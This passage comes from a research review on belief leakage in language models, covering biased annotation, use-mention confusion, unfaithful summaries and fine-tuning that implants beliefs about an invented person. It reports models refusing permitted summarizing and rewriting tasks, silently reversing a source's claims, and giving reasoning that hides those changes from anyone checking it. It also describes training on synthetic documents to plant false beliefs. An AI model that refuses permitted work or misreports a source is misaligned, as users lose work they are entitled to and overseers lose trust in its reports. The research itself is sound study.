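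| Qwen, hate speech | 93.5% | 53.3% | 1.43 | −0.80 |
| Zephyr, offensive | 27.1% | 3.1% | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| Mistral, offensive | 68.8% | 16.5% | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| Qwen, offensive | 73.7% | 18.1% | 1.55 | 0.14 |

The models differ mainly in how readily they apply a label (*c*), and hardly at all in how well they tell harmful tweets from harmless ones (*d′*). Zephyr had a very high threshold for labelling a tweet offensive, and Mistral had a low one for labelling a tweet hateful. Each model's threshold also varied from label to label, so a general tendency to avoid harsh labels cannot fully explain the differences.

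### Quoting a view and holding it

Someone who writes that it is wrong to call vaccines "an experimental gene therapy" mentions the phrase without using it. A coder who misses this distinction will record a critic of the view as someone who holds it. Overgaard's comparison of bracketing to quotation relies on the same distinction.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can distinguish making a statement (use) from referring to it (mention). The test paired hateful and false statements with replies that rebutted them. GPT-4, the best model tested, mistook mention for use in 20 percent of the replies to hate speech and 23 percent of the replies to misinformation, and made the opposite mistake in about 4 percent of cases. In a separate test, it labelled replies as hate speech or misinformation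 15.8 percent of the time when it had mistaken mention for use, compared with 4.5 percent otherwise. Teaching the models the distinction in the prompt reduced these errors.

Newer models still make this mistake. Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, labeled 63,000 passages as showing solidarity with migrants, opposition to it ("anti-solidarity"), a mixture or neither. They removed the speaker's name and party from the prompt, but the errors still differed by party. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5 applied the anti-solidarity label too often to speeches by the Greens and the Left, largely because those speakers were describing anti-migrant positions in order to attack them. In an audit of 479 anti-solidarity labels that these two models and gpt-oss-120B gave to speeches from 2015 onward, 7.9 percent attributed a position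 to a speaker who was criticizing it.

The models seem to have reacted to hostile wording without tracking whose view it expressed. Nothing suggests that their opinions about migration caused this.

Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, describes an even plainer case of reacting to wording, and in recent models. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you." Among news comments that human raters considered harmless, it flagged 12 percent of those without a "you" and 51 percent of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 percent of the same groups. All seven models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, too often flagged comments containing "you."

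The mistake created a false trend because people address each other more often deep in a thread of replies. In Haiku's labels, toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while in the human labels it falls by 0.12. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise. Yue also proved that good overall agreement with human labels cannot rule out such errors. Even with a kappa of 0.9, a model's labels could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

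### Naming the rhetoric of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that models can label rhetoric in texts they reject comes from *CONSPIRED*, in which Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) collected 1,974 excerpts from conspiracy articles and labeled each with up to six traits of conspiratorial thinking. An author who is "immune to evidence," for example, treats any counterevidence as part of the plot. The labels describe how an argument works, whether or not its claim is true. The researchers note that some conspiracy theories turn out to be correct.

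The study scores models by macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of true cases that the model finds with the share of its own uses of the label that are right. Macro-F1 averages this over all labels, so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Here are the best scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Main trait | All traits |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common trait | 16.7 | 13.9 |
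| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.6 | 43.4 |
| Human annotators | 69.7 | 62.3 |

The models came fairly close to the human annotators at naming the main trait, but not at listing every trait. The real gap may be smaller, because the reference labels were made by reviewing and correcting those annotators' own labels, which favors the human score. A second expert who relabeled 31 excerpts agreed only moderately with the reference labels.

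Disbelief could not have produced these scores. Every excerpt comes from a conspiracy article, so a model that only noticed that the claims were false would have no way to tell an author who is immune to evidence from one who poses as a persecuted hero. It had to read the rhetoric. The test leaves open whether a model would apply the same labels to a text it agrees with. An article that dismisses every objection to a true claim may also be immune to evidence, and a model might call it confident instead. (The study's other half, on rewriting such passages, belongs to the next section.)

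People also find these labels difficult to assign. When the annotators marked where traits appeared and which traits they were, their agreement was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Bates and colleagues cite a similar figure, 0.54, for labeling fallacies. A model's label for a fallacy or propaganda technique may therefore be defensible even when it differs from the human label.

In Sobhy's headlines, moral judgments seem to divide models more than descriptions do. The three models were unanimous 85.5 percent of the time on whether a headline showed conflict, but only 53.4 percent of the time on whether it presented a party as legitimate. General difficulty does not fully explain this gap, because the two human coders agreed slightly better on legitimacy (a kappa of 0.64) than on whether a party was the aggressor or the target (0.61), while the models were unanimous much less often on legitimacy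 than on those roles (68.7 percent). The human and model figures come from different samples, so this is only a hint, but a coder's own opinion of a party would also be most likely to matter when judging legitimacy.

### Correcting the totals with human labels

Researchers can remove much of the error from their estimates without knowing what caused it. They ask people to label a random sample of the texts and measure how far off the model is. Suppose a model labels 75 percent of 100,000 tweets as hateful. In a random sample of 1,000, the model also labels 75 percent as hateful, but people label only 43 percent that way. The researchers then lower the estimate for the whole collection by 32 points, to 43 percent. The human labels alone would give the same estimate, but if the model's labels correlate strongly enough with them, using both gives a smaller margin of error.

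Kostikova and colleagues used a more general version called design-based supervised learning (DSL), which also works for trends. It gives each text *i* an adjusted score:

*Ỹᵢ* = *ĝᵢ* + (*Rᵢ* / *πᵢ*)(*Yᵢ* − *ĝᵢ*)

Here *ĝᵢ* is a prediction of the human label, based on the models' labels and facts such as the decade. *Yᵢ* is the human label. *Rᵢ* is 1 if people labeled the text and 0 otherwise, and *πᵢ* is the probability that the text would be selected for human labeling.

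Suppose people label a sample of one text in 20, and the prediction for a certain text is 0.7. Its score stays at 0.7 if it is not in the sample, but becomes 0.7 + 20 × 0.3 = 6.7 if it is and people give it the label. That score makes no sense for a single text, but each labeled text stands in for 20, so the total is correct on average over repeated samples, even if the predictions are poor.

To test the correction method, Kostikova and colleagues hid about 80 percent of the human labels on the 2,184 labeled passages, then tried to recover each label's share in each decade. For the broad categories, correction reduced the typical error of three models' combined labels from 7.7 percentage points to 4.2. For the detailed types of solidarity and anti-solidarity, it reduced the error from 8.6 points to 4.0. Before correction, the models had overcounted appeals to shared membership and undercounted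 appeals to compassion. The correction was less stable for rare labels, and it slightly worsened the estimates for "mixed," which were already good.

GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B came close to the human coders' level of agreement with each other, but letting the models vote was a poor substitute for human labels because they tended to make the same mistakes. When a vote among three open models gave the wrong answer, all three were wrong 67 percent of the time.

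A correction can also increase the error if it assumes that the model is equally unreliable on all texts. When Yue adjusted Haiku's labels using one pair of error rates for all comments, the false rise in toxicity more than doubled, to 2.02 points per level, because the real error rate depended on how deep a comment was. Human labels for a random sample of comments avoid this assumption. Yue made the sample more efficient by giving the comments that most affected the trend a higher, but known, probability of selection. A thousand human labels were then enough to rule out Haiku's result.

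Kotte recommends labeling some texts before starting a project, even if only 50 to 100. A random sample of 100 has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. A sample that size could detect Mistral's 32-point error on hate speech, but not an effect as small as the 6.7 points that the Social Democrats' name added.

Corrected totals estimate how the human coders would have labelled the whole collection, including their mistakes. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) found that people's labels differ significantly with their gender and political identity, so the choice of coders can change the result. Coders who see party names will also carry their reactions to the Greens and the Freedom Party into the corrected estimate. Researchers who hide those names from the model need to hide them from the people who check it too.

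## Summarizing, rewriting and reporting claims the model rejects

A model that summarizes, rewrites or translates a text has to repeat the text's claims, which it never has to do when labeling a headline, so its beliefs have more ways to change the result. Suppose a user pastes in an article reporting that a large study confirmed that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and asks for a one-sentence summary. The table shows what the model might write. Most of the table's categories come from *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the one on persuasiveness ratings.

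| Response | What the model writes | Does it break the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | "The study confirmed that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon." | No |
| Attribution | "According to the study, the Great Wall is visible from the Moon." | No, if the model attributes true claims in the same way |
| Separate disclaimer | "The study confirmed that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. [Note: This is false.]" | No, unless the user wanted only the summary |
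| Hedging | "The study suggests that the Great Wall may be visible from the Moon." | Yes |
| Loaded wording | "The study falsely claims that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon." | Yes |
| Blended correction | "The study found that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. However, it is too narrow to see from there." | Yes |
| Reframing | "In this satire, scientists see the Great Wall from the Moon." | Yes |
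| Refusal | "I can't summarize misinformation." | Yes, but the user can tell |
| Silent correction | "The study confirmed that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon." | Yes, and the user can't tell |

The blended correction fails the task because a reader can't tell whether the second sentence comes from the study or the model. The silent correction is worse because it misreports the study the user asked about, even though its claim about the Wall is correct.

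### Repeating what the user believes

The simplest claim for a model to report is one that the user has just stated. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), which includes a test of this. In the questions described earlier, a user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it.

The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 percent on true beliefs to 64.4 percent on false ones. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent.

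Models acknowledge false beliefs much more reliably when the beliefs belong to someone other than the user. According to a press release of the same title from Nature Asia (2025), models released since GPT-4o were on average 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user wrote "I believe that." When the prompt said "Mary believes that," their accuracy fell by only 1.6 percent. For older models the figures were 38.6 and 15.5 percent. Newer models can evidently distinguish whether someone holds a belief from whether it is true, but they seem to treat a user's own mistake as something to correct. A third party's document is more like Mary's belief than the user's, so the first-person results may exaggerate how badly models would summarize it.

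James Zou, who co-led the study, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. A user tells ChatGPT that people use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks what percentage the user believes people use. Zou says the model explains that this is a myth instead of answering "10 percent." A model that gives advice has to identify what the user believes, just as a doctor or tutor has to know what someone thinks before trying to change their mind.

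### Answering a different question

KaBLE tests only the verb "believe." Nguyen and Salim tried 18 expressions on its 500 true and 500 false statements, using ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. The gap between accuracy on true and false claims ranged from 50 points for "I vaguely remember" to −14 points for "I seriously doubt."

When asked "I seriously doubt that X. Do I seriously doubt that X?", the models were right 69.1 percent of the time when X was false and only 54.4 percent when it was true. This negative gap suggests that false statements aren't just harder to process, because models would then do worse on them whatever the verb. A user who doubts a true claim is mistaken, so a model that checks whether the user is right will answer no. The same check explains the positive gap for "believe."

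The effect of the fact-checking instructions described earlier was not limited to verbs such as "believe." These are the average accuracies on false claims, in percent, including those for a version that merely permitted fact-checking:

| Expression | No instruction | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe," "think," "suppose," "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
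| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

All three instructions also reminded the model that the question was about "the user's stated belief," so the version that permitted fact-checking gives a rough estimate of the reminder's own effect. For the positive verbs, that version raised accuracy by 8.5 points, and forbidding fact-checking added another 24.

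The models' written reasoning supports the same explanation. In 42.9 percent of a sample of 9,000 responses, the models checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, those responses were right 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for the rest. In one prompt, the user supposed that the First Crusade aimed to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B began, "The question asks if the statement within it is true," corrected the history, and answered no, although the prompt had not asked whether the statement was true.

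The averages combine very different results from individual models. With "believe," the gap was 3 points for Gemma 3 27B and 7 for Llama 3.3 70B, but 61 for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which is newer than both. Accuracy also depended on how firmly the user stated the belief. The five largest models were at least 73 percent accurate when the user claimed to be 0 to 80 percent confident. At 100 percent, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points.

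The wording of the question partly explains these results. People rarely say something and then ask the listener to repeat it, so a model might reasonably interpret the question as a more useful one. The prompt also told models to pick the "most accurate option," as in a quiz. The results show that models can confuse two tasks, but not how often they would do so when given an ordinary request for a summary.

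### Turning down attention to the claim

Nguyen and Salim also looked for the confusion in the models' attention, the mechanism that controls how much each new token draws on each earlier one. They measured what share of attention the claim received just before the answer began. For false claims, this share was higher in all ten models when the answer was wrong, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. Claim length did not explain the difference.

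High attention could be a side effect of fact-checking rather than a cause of the wrong answer. To find out, Nguyen and Salim weakened it while the model wrote its answer, by adding a negative number α to each score *s* that governs attention from an answer token to a token in the claim:

*s′* = *s* + α

Attention weights are proportional to *e* raised to the power of the score. An α of −2 therefore cuts the weight on the claim to about 14 percent of its former value, before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The model can still use information about the claim that is already contained in its representations of other parts of the prompt.

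Setting α to −2 in Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 59 to 71 percent. A greater tendency to say yes would also have raised accuracy, so Nguyen and Salim asked the model, "Is it true that X?" On false claims, its accuracy on that question fell only from 83 to 80 percent. Attention to the claim therefore helps cause the error in this model.

None of the other nine models clearly benefited. Some were already near 100 percent, but Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B did not improve either, even though it averaged only about 65 percent across true and false beliefs. A plain instruction not to fact-check was far more effective, raising Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs from 51 to 92 percent in the main experiment.

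### Summarizing documents that make false claims

Zahraei and colleagues ran the most direct test of summaries. They built 940 pairs of documents, each document averaging 264 words and presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. Both documents in a pair use the same template, but one states a claim that models should accept, such as "The Earth orbits around the Sun," and the other states one they should reject. Each of 22 models and training checkpoints summarized every document in one sentence. A model judge then decided whether each summary was faithful, and adding a separate disclaimer did not make a summary unfaithful. The judge's verdicts matched the majority verdict of five human raters in all 100 sampled cases.

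The table gives the percentage of faithful summaries for six of the models.

| Model | Accepted claim | Rejected claim | Rejected claim, reasoning first | Rejected claim, told to report only the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 66.7 | 10.3 | 75.5 |
| Tulu-3-70B | 96.6 | 65.2 | 68.9 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.7 | 69.6 | 54.3 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 96.1 |
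| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0 | 83.2 | 71.6 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 97.4 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 80.1 |

All 22 models were less faithful to the rejected claims, by 3.8 to 32.3 points. Lack of skill can't explain this gap, because the same models summarized the matching documents almost perfectly. Larger models did worse than smaller ones in the same family, perhaps because they have firmer beliefs and spot a conflict more reliably. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version.

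The gap averaged 30.7 points for misinformation and social stereotypes and 16.8 points for plain facts and mathematics. Models may respond to the first group with caution as well as disbelief. Caution is a less likely explanation for the second, since repeating a source's mathematical error in a summary harms nobody, so the smaller gap is better evidence of belief leakage.

On contested political, moral and scientific questions, the average gap was about zero. Models summarized a one-sided document arguing that sex education should teach only abstinence about as faithfully as its counterpart. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a model must hold a confident belief before it distorts a summary, but they did not ask each model what it believed. The contested questions also include the claim that the Armenian genocide is "a disputed historical claim exaggerated for political purposes," which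 many models probably reject, so disbelief may not always be enough to distort a summary.

A single faithfulness rate also combines very different failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6 percent of the documents containing misinformation or stereotypes. Refusals, which are not leakage, account for more than half of its failures overall. With facts and mathematics, Claude usually failed by adding a correction to the summary. GPT-4o reversed 14.5 percent of the claims in the misinformation and stereotype group without saying so. A version of Tulu-3-70B reversed 6.2 percent of them before preference training and 46.9 percent after it.

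Zahraei and colleagues retrained a small model without its safety training examples. After preference training, its gap on misinformation and stereotypes was 32.9 points, compared with 40.4 with them. They call safety training a primary driver of the problem, but about four fifths of the gap remained without it. Retraining Tulu-3-8B to prefer faithful summaries of false documents worked better, reducing its overall gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not check whether this made the model less safe in other ways.

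### Reasoning and instructions

Asking for reasoning first made Llama-3.1-70B much less faithful and Tulu-3-70B slightly more faithful. Claude's faithfulness to rejected claims fell to 10.3 percent. This is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret, because its faithfulness to accepted claims also fell, to 42.4 percent. In most of its reasoning, Claude argued that the document was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy. It had reason to, since the studies were invented and no real institution would announce that it had proved a racial stereotype. But the user had asked only what the document claimed.

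GPT-4o's reasoning was less revealing. When the model changed a claim, its reasoning most often discussed the document's structure or style and did not mention the change, so someone who read that reasoning to check the summary would find nothing wrong.

An instruction to report only what the document stated, without adding any knowledge or opinion, made most models more faithful. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rose above 95 percent. The instruction worked much better than similar ones did for persuasiveness ratings, probably because the text determines what a faithful summary must contain. But three of the 15 models in this part of the experiment lost between 2 and 7 points. Without the instruction, Gemma-3-12B often reported a stereotype accurately and then added a note of disagreement. The instruction banned such notes, and the model began to distort the claims instead, which lowered its faithfulness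 on stereotypes from 86.9 to 60.6 percent.

When Zahraei and colleagues asked models to copy out a document's conclusion word for word, most open-weight models did well, but Claude still had a gap of 45.4 points, the largest in the study. There are no usable results for any newer model.

The judge's guidelines were strict in treating "according to the document" and "claims" as hedging, since a good summary often needs such phrases. The judge applied the same rule to both documents in a pair, so the gap still shows that models treated them differently, but it does not show that every difference would mislead a reader.

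This matters more for a second test, in which seven models summarized 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Without reasoning, between 37.2 and 45.7 percent of summaries were unfaithful, depending on the model, mostly because of hedging. Only 2 of 4,592 responses silently reversed the claim. Disbelief may explain little of the hedging, because "The poster claims that ..." is a normal way to summarize a forum post and the test had no matching posts with true claims. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that models reversed fewer claims in this test because casual posts are less assertive than the invented studies. That would fit Nguyen and Salim's finding that models were most likely to override users who said they were 100 percent confident.

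### Turning false data into sentences

Models can be almost perfectly faithful to false information when the task is narrow. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models turn short lists of facts into sentences in four languages. Each entry consisted of a subject, a relation and an object, so a false one might read "Great Wall | visible from | Moon." The true entries came from Czech and Slovak local knowledge. The researchers made a false set by swapping in other real names, places or dates, and a third set by swapping in invented ones.

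A model judge, Kimi K3, scored the sentences for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Those based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower than those based on true data. Even this gap may be an artifact, because on a sample that people had also scored, Kimi overrated sentences based on true data by 0.35 points and those based on false data by only 0.16. The difference between those two errors is almost four times the size of the gap. Another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, agreed less closely with human scores and put the penalty for false data at 0.18 points, which a study using that judge alone would have reported as a clear effect of belief.

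One possible explanation is that the models didn't know the facts were false. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to classify each list as true, false or fictional, the best model was right only 54.2 percent of the time. But they also sorted the results by each model's own answer, which comes closer to measuring belief than most studies in this field do. The large models scored 4.94 on data they considered true and 4.92 on data they considered false. Medium-sized models did slightly better on data they considered false, and only the small models did clearly worse, though those scores combine models of very different ability.

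Models occasionally make errors that seem to come from their own beliefs. When one list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, instead. It also rejected 1848 as an album's release date because the singer had not yet been born. A model may correct glaring mistakes like these but not mistakes about less familiar facts.

### Answering from impossible medical evidence

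Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) were concerned that models were too faithful to medical evidence. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, they started with 203 questions that ask whether clinical trials supplied in the prompt found an outcome to be higher, lower or the same with a treatment compared with an alternative. They then replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. Models could also answer that the result was uncertain.

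Without the trials, the nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-405B, were more often uncertain about the substitutes than about the real treatments. With the trials, they gave the answer the evidence supported about as often for a substitute such as a bowling ball as for the original medicine. None refused. Even when the prompt encouraged skepticism, no model was more than 13 percentage points more likely to choose "uncertain" for the substitutes than for the real treatments.

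Their reasoning sometimes showed that they had noticed a problem. One response said that the presence of cocaine in an HIV treatment cast doubt on the article. Another suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, absorbable material. But a third planned, with no sign of concern, to subtract the standard group's results from those of the "ladder" group.

Mo and colleagues find this alarming, but the questions began with words such as "Given these studies." Read literally, they were about what the trials found, and the models answered correctly, as bracketing requires, even if a doctor would also want a warning.

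It is less clear why models that readily accept trials of mustard gas distort summaries of other false claims. The subject alone can't explain the difference, since GPT-4o was faithful to only 64.4 percent of documents containing health or scientific misinformation. One likely reason is that the trials include results from which a model can work out the answer, much as it can work out whether a syllogism is valid. The documents in the summary experiment mostly just repeat a conclusion, so the model has little to work with except the claim it rejects. No study has tested this explanation by giving the same models the same false claim with and without supporting data.

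### Rewriting and translating

Rewriting is more demanding for a model than summarizing, because the rewrite may make a false claim more convincing. In the second half of the ConspirED study, Bates and colleagues gave six models 50 excerpts from conspiracy articles and 50 false claims on similar subjects from a collection of fact-checks. They told the models, "Rewrite this to sound more journalistic."

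On average, the models simply complied with 40.3 percent of requests to rewrite conspiracy excerpts and 19.7 percent of those to rewrite fact-checked claims. Otherwise they refused, or flagged a problem while still engaging with the text. Bates and colleagues treat compliance as the failure because it produces polished misinformation. Someone who needed an accurate rewrite would instead count the other responses as failures, about 60 and 80 percent of the totals.

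The difference between the two sources may be due mostly to length and familiarity rather than to conspiracy theories. The excerpts were 80 to 120 words long, while the fact-checked claims were single sentences, which gave models little to rewrite besides the claim. The fact-checks are also more likely to have appeared in training data, so models may have recognized them. The experiment didn't have models rewrite true claims in the same style, so it can't show how much their disbelief mattered. Journalists are also supposed to attribute and check claims, so a model that added "without providing evidence" could have been following the instruction to write in a "journalistic" style.

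The models differed more in how often they refused than in how well they identified rhetorical traits. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as good as GPT-4o at naming the traits of conspiracy texts, but it refused to rewrite 44 percent of the excerpts, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 refused 2 percent of the conspiracy excerpts and 48 percent of the fact-checked claims. Bates and colleagues suggest that Claude was more consistent because Anthropic trains it on feedback guided by written principles, but they did not test this. When they gave GPT-4o the whole collection of excerpts, it refused 10.3 percent. Refusals were associated with only two of the six traits: accusing people of evil intentions and dismissing all counterevidence.

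Language models sometimes clean up vulgar wording when they translate, even though the task seems to leave no room for their opinions. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, tested three small models on social media posts. Gemma 2 9B translated a French vulgarity about a bad start to the day as "a rough awakening," but wrote "a shitty wake-up" when instructed to preserve profanity. Llama 3.1 8B refused more requests when its guidelines mentioned profanity. Its refusal rate was at most 3 percent in any of the four collections of posts without such guidelines, and up to 8 percent with them.

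These models reacted to offensive words rather than false claims, so this isn't belief leakage. But it shows that models can soften a text for reasons unrelated to its truth, and tests of rewriting therefore need true but offensive texts as a control. There seems to be no comparable test of whether models translate false claims less faithfully than true ones.

### When a model should correct its source

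*From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) scores answers to questions that contain false claims. An answer earns the top score of 5 if it points out the error and then answers the question correctly, but only a 2 if it ignores the error. This scoring makes sense for a question such as "Why can astronauts see the Great Wall from the Moon?", because the user wants to know about the world. But a model that learns to correct every false claim may also correct one that a user has asked it to report. Nguyen and Salim point out the opposite risk, that an instruction that stops unwanted fact-checking could also suppress corrections that users need.

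Zahraei and colleagues distinguish reporting a source from advising a user. If someone asks whether to drink bleach, a model should not repeat a document that recommends it. But a clinical note should record the symptoms a patient described, even if they make no medical sense, because the doctor may need to know exactly what the patient said. The same applies to a lawyer summarizing the other side's case.

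Many requests fall between these two. A patient who asks what several trials found about a treatment probably also wants to know whether to take it. Mo and colleagues object that current models do not seem to distinguish between the two kinds of request at all, but they do not say how models should classify cases like this one.

Whatever the answer to that question, a model should never silently correct a source's claim. If it does, a user who wants a faithful report won't learn what the source claimed. The correction also fails a user who wants the truth, because someone who reads that the study found the Great Wall invisible from the Moon will keep trusting a study that got it wrong.

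A faithful summary with a separate disclaimer serves both users, and it lets them disagree with the model when the model is wrong. It works less well for software that processes thousands of summaries and expects only a summary in each output, unless the software has a separate field for comments. Gemma-3-12B's decline suggests that users should ask models to keep their objections separate rather than forbid them, though Zahraei and colleagues did not test that instruction.

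## Implanting beliefs and looking inside the model

Most of the experiments so far compare a model's answers about a claim it accepts and a claim it rejects. Even when the two claims are well matched, they differ in more than whether the model believes them. For example, the true one probably appeared more often in the model's training data. Testing more pairs does not help, because true claims tend to differ from false ones in the same ways across pairs.

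Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the text the same and changing the belief. They can train a model to believe something new, then compare its ratings of the same sentence before and after training. They can also alter the internal activity that seems to carry the belief and see whether the analysis changes, much as Nguyen and Salim weakened a model's attention to a claim.

### A person who does not exist

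The fictional person in the study by Zahraei and colleagues is called Dr. Soriel Anvik. They fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising Anvik and, separately, on 836 documents criticizing him. They then asked how persuasive various texts about him were, on the usual scale from 1 to 7. These are some of the largest changes:

| Text | Training documents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Soriel Anvik is honest." | Praise | 1 | 6 |
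| A strong argument that his work is evil | Praise | 7 | 1 |
| "Soriel Anvik is a criminal." | Criticism | 1 | 7 |
| "Soriel Anvik is not smart." | Criticism | 1 | 7 |
| "Soriel Anvik is compassionate." | Criticism | 7 | 1 |

The scale allows a change of at most 6 points, and the typical change was much smaller. After the praise, scores for positive statements rose by about 1.2 points on average, and scores for the stronger negative arguments fell by about 1.1. After the criticism, scores for negative statements rose by 1.3 points and scores for positive ones fell by 1.7.

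The average changes are more reliable than the largest individual ones, because the original model's ratings were erratic. It gave "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" a 7, although the sentence offers no reasons and the model had not been trained on anything about him, but it gave "Soriel Anvik is honest" a 1. The largest changes tend to come from sentences that happened to start at one end of the scale. On average, the two sides still moved apart by roughly 2 to 3 points, at least as much as the 1.83-point gap the same model showed on real harmful claims.

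The experiment rules out several explanations that the earlier results left open. The model cannot have been giving higher ratings for accuracy, because there are no facts about Anvik. The wording cannot explain the change in ratings, because each sentence stayed the same. A general shift in scores cannot explain it either, because some ratings rose while others fell, and the changes reversed when the documents did. Caution is also an unlikely cause, since a cautious model should not rate an unsupported accusation of crime highly, and this one gave it a 7.

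### What else the training may have changed

Documents that praise someone also teach a model to associate the name with approving words. The model might then give "Soriel Anvik is honest" a high score because the sentence fits that association, without treating it as true. Ratings can follow such associations. Gemma-2-9B gave "Black people should be allowed to own property" a 7 and the same sentence about white people a 1, with the explanation that the second sentence perpetuates racism. If asked directly, Gemma would presumably answer that white people may own property, so the low score probably reflects the kind of text in which similar sentences appeared during training. Zahraei and colleagues found a matching imbalance in WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, which has 157 claims of white superiority for models to refuse and no claims of Black superiority.

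Researchers could separate belief from sentiment by implanting facts that are neither flattering nor insulting. They might train one copy of the model on documents in which Anvik was born in Oslo and another on documents in which he was born in Bergen, then have both rate the same arguments about his birthplace.

Heavy fine-tuning could also have damaged the model. The training on criticism went through its 836 documents 500 times and adjusted all of the model's weights. The training on praise was gentler, making 40 passes and adjusting only a small add-on to the model. The standard recipe of Slocum and colleagues uses 40,000 synthetic documents about a fact and mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without measures like this, their models kept mentioning the fact in answers to unrelated questions. They also found that varied documents were a key reason implanted beliefs carried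 over to new tasks, and 500 passes through the same few hundred documents provide little variety.

The critical documents had a stable effect after 100, 300 and 500 passes, so the last 400 passes did not create it. But 100 passes is already a lot. Any damage to the model from that much training can't alone explain why the ratings moved in the direction of the training, though it may have made the changes more extreme.

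Even training on many varied documents can have side effects. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether people, places and things were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling the two apart. A model with this problem might rate statements about any unfamiliar person differently, so a study like the Anvik one needs a second invented person who never appears in the training documents.

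It is at least plausible that the model came to believe that Anvik is honest. Slocum and colleagues implanted facts most deeply when the facts concerned events after their model's training data ended, about which it had no earlier knowledge to overcome. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained to separate implanted falsehoods from real knowledge failed on every fact of this kind. A model likewise has no earlier knowledge of Anvik. But Sutradhar and Roger point out that behavior alone cannot prove belief, because training can teach a model to say that it believes something.

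They looked for better evidence with a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity partway through its processing into words. When the original Qwen3-8B processed a false statement, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. After the model was trained on documents that asserted the statement, those words mostly did not appear. The same check on the Anvik models could show whether they internally represent the praise or criticism as unfounded.

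Sutradhar and Roger also developed a way to change a model's beliefs without a separate training run for each one. They trained a single model on thousands of false facts, each placed in a marked part of the prompt before a document that treated it as true. The model then often accepted new facts placed there. On simple questions, it answered as if a new fact were its own knowledge 86 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the original model. Researchers could use such a model to reverse many beliefs and have it rate the same texts under each version. However, the model gave up these beliefs more easily when challenged than beliefs implanted by separate training, so finding no leakage would be weak evidence that there is none.

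### The bias across the stages of Tulu-3

The developers of Tulu-3 published a version of the model after each stage of post-training, so Zahraei and colleagues could measure when the bias in its persuasiveness ratings grew. The table shows the gap in points between the 8-billion-parameter model's ratings of negated and original claims, averaged over the study's four prompts.

| Version | Harmful claims | Misinformation |
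|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 2.40 | 3.24 |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.41 | 3.17 |

Preference training increased the gap by 28 percent for harmful claims and 34 percent for misinformation. This agrees with the summarization study, in which preference training made a larger version of Tulu-3 reverse more claims. The last training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems, had little effect on the gap.

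However, more than three quarters of the final gap was already there before preference training. The comparison starts after supervised fine-tuning, so it cannot show how much of that came from pretraining. The gap could also widen without more leakage. If preference training made the model use the ends of the scale more often, the gap between any two texts that it scored differently would grow. Comparing the scores of strong and weak arguments for the same claim at each stage would show whether this happened.

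Zahraei and colleagues attribute the bias to the training data rather than the training method because it persists through all three stages. That does not follow, since each stage changes both the data and the method. Training the same model on the same preferences with two different methods would be a better test.

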